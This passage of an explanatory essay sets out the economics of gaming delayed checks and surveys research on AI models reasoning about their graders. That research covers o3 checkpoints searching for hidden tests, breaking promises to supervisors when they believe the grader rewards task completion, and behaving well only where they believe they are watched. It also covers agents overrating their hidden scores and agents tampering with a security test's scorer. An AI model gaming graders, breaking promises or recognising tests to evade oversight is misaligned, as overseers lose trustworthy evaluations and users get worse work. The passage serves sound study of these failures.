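Each paper's experiments show a weakness in the other's method. Farquhar and colleagues say their loan experiment with the frozen model shows how hindsight feedback can fail. But an overseer who believes whatever the agent says will produce inflated forecasts, as the satisfied shoppers did. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current step, and they warn that letting the agent explain its actions to the overseer can make hacking within a single step more likely.

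The results differ largely because of what the outcome measured and who made the forecast. In the shopping tests, the outcome measured what the designers cared about, and the forecast came from a customer whom the chatbot had just been trying to please. In the loan tests, the outcome was designed to reward discrimination, so any training that linked the summary to the outcome rewarded the model for including the applicant's nationality. The overseer, by contrast, based its approval on something it could judge by reading the summary, even if it missed the tone.

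Outcomes are a better guide than forecasts when they measure the right thing and the agent can affect them only through the quality of its work. Forecasts are better when the agent has other ways to affect the outcome and the overseer can judge each step without relying on the agent's account of it. A programmer who reads ten lines of the import and finds a fixed date format can forecast Friday's failure without waiting or simulating anything. If the import has 5,000 lines and the programmer reads only the agent's summary, running a frozen copy on new files is safer.

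The shop could combine both methods on the same job by grading the frozen code on its results and having someone approve in advance any action that affects anything outside the code, such as an email to a supplier or a change to the error log. An email that made the late check easier to pass would then bring no reward for doing so, provided the shop also tests formats that no supplier chose. Neither paper tested this combination.

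### Predicting the late result from early signs

Companies that run many experiments often can't wait for long-term results, so they estimate them from early ones. Athey and colleagues developed a widely used method, the surrogate index, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. Call the long-term outcome Y, the early signs S, and whatever was known beforehand X. From past records, the company calculates

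index(S, X) = average Y among past cases with early signs S and background X.

It then runs a short experiment, calculates the index for each case, and averages it separately for cases with and without the new treatment. The difference between the two averages is the estimated long-term effect.

The method needs three assumptions. First, the treated and untreated cases must be comparable, as they are when the company assigns the treatment at random. Second, once S and X are known, the treatment must give no further information about Y, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the relationship between the early signs and the outcome must be the same in the past records as in the new experiment.

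Suppose that 95% of past imports with no errors in their first week went on to pass the week-four check, compared with 45% of the others. If 90% of careful imports and 10% of hard-coded ones have a clean first week, the index is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

for careful imports and

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50

for hard-coded ones. The shop has estimated a D of 0.4 after one week instead of four.

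Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the surrogate index on 200 experiments at Netflix. They used 14 days of data to predict the effect on day 63. The early measure was the same as the long-term one, taken sooner. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an autosurrogate. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the index found 79% of the experiments with a significant benefit on day 63 by one count, and 65% by another.

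These figures are compatible because most changes probably made no clear difference, and the index and the long-term result easily agree on those. If 10 changes in 100 help, and the index misses three of them and wrongly picks two others, it still agrees with the long-term result 95% of the time. A shop that used such an index to choose contractors would make few mistakes overall but could turn away many of the best ones.

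Combining early signs to best predict the outcome also works better than simply maximising them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers to target by their effect on revenue over 18 months. A policy based on the surrogate index detectably beat the company's existing approach, but a policy that directly maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not.

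Surrogacy can fail even when nobody is gaming the early signs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways this can happen. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the early signs miss, which is a reason to include many signs. Or some hidden factor may affect both the signs and the outcome. Well-organised suppliers, for instance, may send tidy files in both the first week and the fourth, so past records would make a clean first week look more useful than it is. In the worst case, a change to a website increases early use but reduces how many people stay, and anyone relying on an index of early use would favour the change.

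Once pay depends on the early signs, a contractor can create these failures on purpose. Suppose the shop pays 100 times the index at the end of the first week. A contractor who hard-codes the import and adds the script that deletes error messages always gets a clean first week. The index is then 0.95, so this contractor earns 95. A careful contractor earns 90 on average and puts in 20 more units of effort. The hard-coded imports pass in week four only half of the time. Surrogacy no longer holds, because two imports with equally clean logs now have different chances of passing in week four, depending on who wrote them. The third assumption fails too, because a clean first week no longer implies the same chance of passing as it did in the old records. Courty and Marschke's test for gaming is designed to detect this kind of change.

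More signs help only if they are hard to fake without doing the work. Comparing the dates in the database with the suppliers' own records each day would be a better sign than the error log, because deleting messages doesn't change the result. The shop also has to keep following some randomly chosen imports to week four and recalculating the index from them. If it did this after the script became common, it would find that a clean log predicted much less, and the contractor would earn less for one. Until it recalculated, the shop would pay more for the hard-coded import than for the careful one.

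## Agents that predict what the later check will look for

A contractor can pass a later check by guessing what it will test, without interfering with the evidence as a contractor who deletes error messages does. Suppose the contractor who hard-coded the import expects the shop to try the small supplier's file. They can add a second fixed format for that supplier in a few minutes, and if the guess is right, the import will pass without being any more durable.

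An agent that predicts what a later check will look for can aim its work at that check, as the job-training centres did with their phone calls before week 13. If it predicts well, it can do this without an announced date or hints from earlier scores.

### What a good guess is worth

The condition R × D > s compares durable work with plain fragile work. To include check-aimed work, let k be what it costs on top of plain fragile work, and let q now be the chance that the contractor guesses the check. (Earlier, q was the pass rate of fragile work, which from here on appears only as part of D.) If the guess is right, check-aimed work passes as often as durable work. If it is wrong, check-aimed work passes only as often as plain fragile work. On average, its pass rate is therefore D × (1 − q) below that of durable work, and durable work pays only when

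R × D × (1 − q) > s − k.

The right-hand side is the effort that check-aimed work still saves after the patch. With a reward of 100, a D of 0.4 and a saving of 20, the left-hand side is 40 × (1 − q). If the patch takes no effort, durable work stops being the better choice once q reaches 0.5. If the patch takes 5 units of effort, that threshold rises to about 0.63.

The shop can respond to better guessing by raising the reward, but the amount it needs soon becomes large.

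| Chance of guessing the check | Reward needed if the patch is free | Reward needed if the patch costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 375 |

The reward never falls below 50 because durable work must also beat plain fragile work.

For a model in training, the limit on q can be much lower. In the earlier example, careful repairs earned the reward in 54% of attempts and hard-coded ones in 47.5%, although hard-coded repairs passed Friday's tests more often. If the model also patches its hard-coded repairs for a guessed check, they earn the reward in a fraction 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.4q) of attempts, which exceeds 54% when q is above about 0.17. The model doesn't need to have a particular check in mind. If it habitually adds a fixed format for every supplier the instructions mention, and the check happens to use those suppliers,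 training will strengthen the habit.

### Models that reason about the grader

Some models reason explicitly about how their work will be graded, though they may guess wrong about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this metagaming, after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, whether the model is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use.

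Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They examined several checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. The researchers used another model to look for metagaming in o3's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem.

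Metagaming became more common as this training went on, both in tests of the model's conduct and in hard engineering tasks. In one test, the researchers gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would falsely claim success. A late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch how it had got around the requirements. Later checkpoints also searched the surrounding files for a grader more often. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

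Safety training had mixed effects. On the impossible programming task, the share of attempts containing metagaming went from 62.1% for the late checkpoint to 58.3% for the released model. On the log test, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about the grader on the log test or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

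Visible metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures leave out any metagaming that the models didn't write down or the monitor didn't flag.

Metagaming isn't misconduct in itself. In a test where the model had to show a safety board its answers to a private survey, it reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but its rate of misconduct ended about where it started. Wondering what the shop will check may also lead a contractor to do a better job. But agents can act badly when they guess wrong about a check. OpenAI agents worked on the scorer of a security test instead of their assigned tasks, partly to get past a check that they wrongly believed existed, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation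 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about the grader to see whether the models' behaviour would change. A chain of thought can't settle this question, because a model may act on a belief without writing it down, or write it down and then ignore it.

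The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos, papers and similar documents that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers couldn't just state a false belief in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test. In one attempt to do that, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that.

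A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may start using it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader and another party wanted different things. To test honesty, they trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped.

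Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise in about 300 attempts in each case.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

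A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint. In one attempt the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, and it broke the promise.

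Højmark and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. The increase was clear on some of the 14 sets of coding tasks and uncertain on others. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply responded more strongly to whatever the documents described.

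To validate the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. It also correctly identified the model trained to please users on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks that model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to tamper with tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

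The evidence for a rise during training comes from one training run of a model that is now old, mostly on short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that people used. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. At the late checkpoint, the rate stayed close to the original when the model believed that the grader rewards finishing the task. It fell to 9% under the opposite belief, and this fall accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two.

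Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, their experiment shows what a model may do once it has a guess about the check. It doesn't measure q, the chance of guessing correctly. The late checkpoint responded to an expected check much as a contractor would, so a mistaken or incomplete idea of the check could mislead it. An accurate belief that honesty counts could also quickly improve its behaviour.

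### How well models forecast their hidden scores

Current models are poor at forecasting how their work will do on cases they haven't seen. In *OWE-Bench*, published in November 2026, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues had 14 models attempt 26 engineering tasks eight times each, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks included designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and rebuilding machine parts from drawings. The graders froze each submission and tested it offline on hidden cases. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 was an estimate of the best attainable result.

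On 21 of the tasks, the researchers could also score the submissions on the cases the agents had been able to use. These scores averaged 18 points higher than the scores on the hidden cases. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored best on the hidden cases, did 14.5 points better on the provided cases, and Gemini 4 Argon did 35 points better.

After each run, the researchers gave the same model the task instructions and the log of its work. They asked it to forecast its scores on the provided and hidden cases, with a range that should contain the hidden score 80% of the time. The model answered in a single step, without tools. The researchers also told it in the prompt that the hidden cases differed from the provided ones and asked for the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious.

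All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average, with average errors ranging from 13 to 40 points. The actual score fell inside the 80% range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%. The models expected to score only 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. On the 14 tasks where they forecast their provided scores closely, they expected a drop of 7 points and the actual drop was 20, so misjudging the provided cases can't explain most of the error.

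Cole and colleagues found that the estimates agents made during their runs were 25 points too high, even though an agent might know more while working than it can later recover from a log. In about half of the runs, the agent named a risk that its solution wouldn't work on other cases, but the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest.

As with *SpecBench*, the difference doesn't prove that agents gamed the provided cases. In two tasks, the provided data came from different machines or regions by design, and without those tasks the difference is 12 points. Cole and colleagues also chose tasks that were difficult for strong models, so forecasts may be better on everyday work.

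The models were better at ranking their attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement possible from picking the best of the eight with hindsight, compared with 50% for picking the one with the highest provided score.

### Forecasting a score is different from guessing the test

The 21-point error isn't an estimate of q, because an agent could know exactly which cases the shop will use and still overrate its own code. It could also correctly forecast a low score without knowing which cases will fail.

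The tests that agents chose to run are closer to what q measures. Cole and colleagues studied one model's failed attempts on each of the seven tasks where provided scores were the worst guide to hidden ones. In five of the seven, the main failure was that the agent never ran a test on cases like the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, built a data store but never ran a full-size test of an unusually large first batch, one of a million rows. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python, but it added shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured its progress only on those programs. This suggests that the agents rarely guessed the hidden tests, although some may have foreseen a case and decided not to spend time on it.

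Telling agents to check more carefully didn't help. The researchers gave new runs of the same model one more hour to improve finished work on two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging the functions in a program. They told some runs to compare every change with the original on the provided cases and to keep the original if nothing did better. Those runs kept the original 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better (difference −0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases did not fall.

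A model that guesses poorly on new tasks may improve with training. The *OWE-Bench* agents received no rewards from the hidden cases, but a model that trains for thousands of episodes with one kind of hidden test can get better at passing that kind. In the import example, a q of only 0.17 is enough to make work aimed at the check the better choice.

The shop could measure q more directly by asking contractors to list the cases they expect and counting how many it then uses. A contractor who benefits from a good guess might not disclose it, so the shop should also run an occasional check of a new kind. Careful repairs would pass this about as often as the usual check, but check-aimed repairs would pass less often. If careful repairs pass 90% of both kinds, and check-aimed repairs pass 80% of the usual checks but only 50% of the new ones, the shop could infer that q is about 0.75.

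### When good prediction does no harm

If the shop draws its checks from real use and may check any part of the work, the contractor's best preparation is to do the work properly, so it doesn't matter how well the contractor predicts the check. Lazear's able students, who study the whole syllabus, do what the school wants. A model that follows the grader will also do what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

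Suppose the later check uses a file from one of ten suppliers, each equally likely. A careful repair passes 90% of the time on any supplier's file, and a hard-coded one passes 50% of the time. The contractor can patch the hard-coded import for one supplier at a cost of 2, which raises its pass rate on that supplier's files to 90%.

| Suppliers patched | Chance that the check uses one of them | Extra expected reward from durable work | Effort that patching still saves |
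|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36 | 18 |
| 5 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Durable work is better until the contractor has patched all ten, and by then patching has cost as much as a careful repair. Even a contractor who knows exactly how the shop chooses files may gain nothing from it.

*OWE-Bench* gives this argument some support. Cole and colleagues grouped the tasks by how the provided cases related to the hidden ones.

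| Provided cases | Tasks | Average points lost on hidden cases | Share of the loss that models expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | about a fifth |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | about half |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | about a quarter |

The averages alone are weak evidence because the groups contain different kinds of task, and the last average falls to 9.0 without the two tasks whose data came from other machines or regions. The results for individual tasks are more informative. On seven of the nine tasks in the first group, agents lost only about 2 points on average, so preparing for the visible cases also prepared them well for the hidden ones.

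The other two tasks in that group were MicroPython, where agents lost 25 points, and a task about compressing a record of database changes, where they lost 54. Across all the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every provided check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. So even when sample cases are a fair guide to the check, an agent can fit its work to the samples alone. The shop would do better to tell contractors the full range of possible checks than to give them a few examples.

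### Checks that cover too little

The argument fails if the check can cover only part of the work. Suppose the shop always draws its checks from its three largest suppliers. Patching all three costs 6, which is 14 less than a careful repair, and passes the check just as often. Prediction is harmless only when preparing for everything the check might cover costs at least as much as doing the work properly. Drawing from all ten suppliers would meet this condition without any more checks.

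Checking also stops at some date, as it did after week 13 for the job-training centres. If the shop stops checking after six months, a contractor who expects the largest supplier to change its format in month eight has no reason to prepare for the change.

Even a check drawn fairly from real use will usually miss rare cases. If a fault affects one delivery in 200 and the check uses 20 random files, it has about a 9.5% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.995²⁰). With 100 at stake, fixing the fault is worth at most 9.5 to the contractor. A contractor who knows the sample size will leave the fault if fixing it costs 10, even if a single wrong date would spoil a lorry-load of fresh food. The shop can correct this by including some of these rare deliveries, where mistakes are costly, in every check. The contractor may well expect them, but this does no harm if handling them properly is the cheapest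 way to pass.

### Checks the agent can recognise

A check may cover everything and still fail if the agent can tell which work will be checked. Suppose the shop secretly checks 60% of its jobs, which is enough to make careful work the better choice on every job. If all the jobs it means to check come from the same email address, contractors can do those carefully and hard-code the rest. The shop then sees excellent results on every job it checks.

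Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that models could do the same. A model that behaves well because it expects monitoring will do so only where it believes someone is watching. A model working with sensitive data, for example, might conclude that the company is less likely to record the model's actions. The released o3 occasionally wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and earlier research found that such remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

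A false sign of a check can also do harm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their experiment, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In ordinary use, the user would have received a wrong answer because of a grader unrelated to the request.

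For the import, the shop can avoid most of these signs by testing a frozen copy on real deliveries. This is harder with an agent that deals with people or controls live systems, because a test server has no real customers and the agent may notice. In that case, the shop could pick some ordinary jobs at random after they are finished and examine the records. If the agent did worse on those than on the planned tests, it may have recognised the tests, although the ordinary jobs could also have been harder.

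### Faults no check can see

Suppose the repaired import gets every date right but also writes the suppliers' passwords to a file that any employee can open. A check that tests only the dates will never find this fault, so D is zero for it. The left-hand side of the payoff condition is then also zero, whatever R and q are, so a larger reward or a less predictable check won't help.

With such faults, a contractor who predicts well may do worse work than one who is unsure. Suppose protecting the passwords takes 20 units of effort. If a contractor thinks there is a 60% chance that the shop will examine them, with a D of 0.4 if it does, he expects to gain 24 by protecting them. A contractor who knows the shop looks only at dates expects to gain nothing.

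In one *OWE-Bench* task, agents had to develop a method for detecting bearing faults that would work on machines they had no data from. Every submission from every model got full marks on the provided cases, but the average score on the hidden ones was 33. If the later check had used only the provided cases, the best and worst submissions would have earned the same reward.

The shop can find some of these faults, for instance by paying a security specialist to read the import's code. But it has to rely on contractors who take care even when they expect no reward to avoid the faults that nobody has thought to look for.
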